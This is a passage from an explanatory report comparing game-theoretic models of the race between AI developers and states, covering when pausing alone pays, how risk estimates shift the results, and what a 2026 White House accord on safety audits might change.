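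If one player thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, it expects to do better by deploying first. The advantage is 16.5 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and 106.5 when the loss is 1,000. The worse this player thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to deploy first. It may be wrong about which system is safer, and if both players think theirs is, both speed up. Anthropic's worry that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused rests on a similar comparison.

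The result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If the rival might wait too, leaving both with 0, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example with equal safety, waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above 30% when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and above 3% when the loss is 1,000. For the player that thinks itself safer, the thresholds are higher, at 66% and 43%, but they also fall as the loss grows.

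A large lead can also make it worthwhile to pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a single choice between racing and pausing by two states, one of them ahead. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins does so safely. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. By the paper's formulas, pausing alone lowers the leading state's chance of winning to 62% but raises its average payoff from 0.45 to 0.51. The other state does better by racing. If the two were level, a catastrophe would have to be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before either would pause against a racing rival.

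### Where the models disagree

| Model | Does slowing down alone pay? | What the rival does | What ends the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, two countries | Not with the payoffs assumed for the agreement; at first it does with the model's own risks | Races throughout | In the main version, the first country to surpass human experts |
| Gan, three labs | No, though partial restraint costs little | Cuts research from 50% to 35% if one lab almost stops | Each lab finishes in its own time |
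| Fudenberg and Koh | Briefly, above the upper cutoff | Races until level, then slows or races on | Only a disaster |
| Tan | No | Deploys if the other player waits | The first deployment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, with a large lead and a sufficiently costly catastrophe | Races | The first state to succeed |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last two columns. In Tan's model, a player that waits gets no second chance, so it never learns whether its example worked. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader can resume racing as soon as the rival shows that it won't slow down, so even a fairly small chance of success justifies trying. Their model is probably a better fit than Tan's for a lab that pauses for a few weeks, while Tan's fits a decision to release a system that nobody could recall.

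The results of both of Gan's models depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows, including the 75% risk and the 18-month period, which are judgements by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule for the three labs lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The agreement between two countries could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4 with a 75% risk, but with a 25% risk it fails almost immediately, because cooperation is no longer worth the cost of monitoring.

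If the period lasts 36 months, a lone pause by the leading country reduces the risk from 87% to 49%, and the best time to begin the pause is after almost 15 months. The catch-up time stays close to twelve months only because Gan fixes it there. In the three-lab model, if an early finish remains equally valuable, a shorter period makes the labs race harder, and they spend 95% of their computing power on research when the period is 12 months, compared with 33% when it is 36.

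Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate real values, but their cutoffs show how faster safety research could affect the leader's decision. If the danger of being ahead of safety is constant, raising the speed of safety research from a half to three quarters halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5 in the example. A hazard of 0.9 would then be above the upper cutoff, so the leader would benefit from a brief slowdown even if it had no hope that its rival would reciprocate.

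### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes from the three-lab model that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by finishing a month earlier.

The accord could make the race somewhat safer. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the modelled risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. A common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4% with the same share for safety. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but they would speed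 up, so it would fall only to 66%.

The model probably overstates this response. It gives no value to revenue from customers, so labs can put everything they don't spend on safety into research. No real company could afford to do that for long. The model also doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

The three-lab model leaves out that audits might let companies see one another's unreleased systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this visibility makes it easier for firms to slow down together. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, and a company has no reason to respond to a rival's slowdown if it does not know about it.
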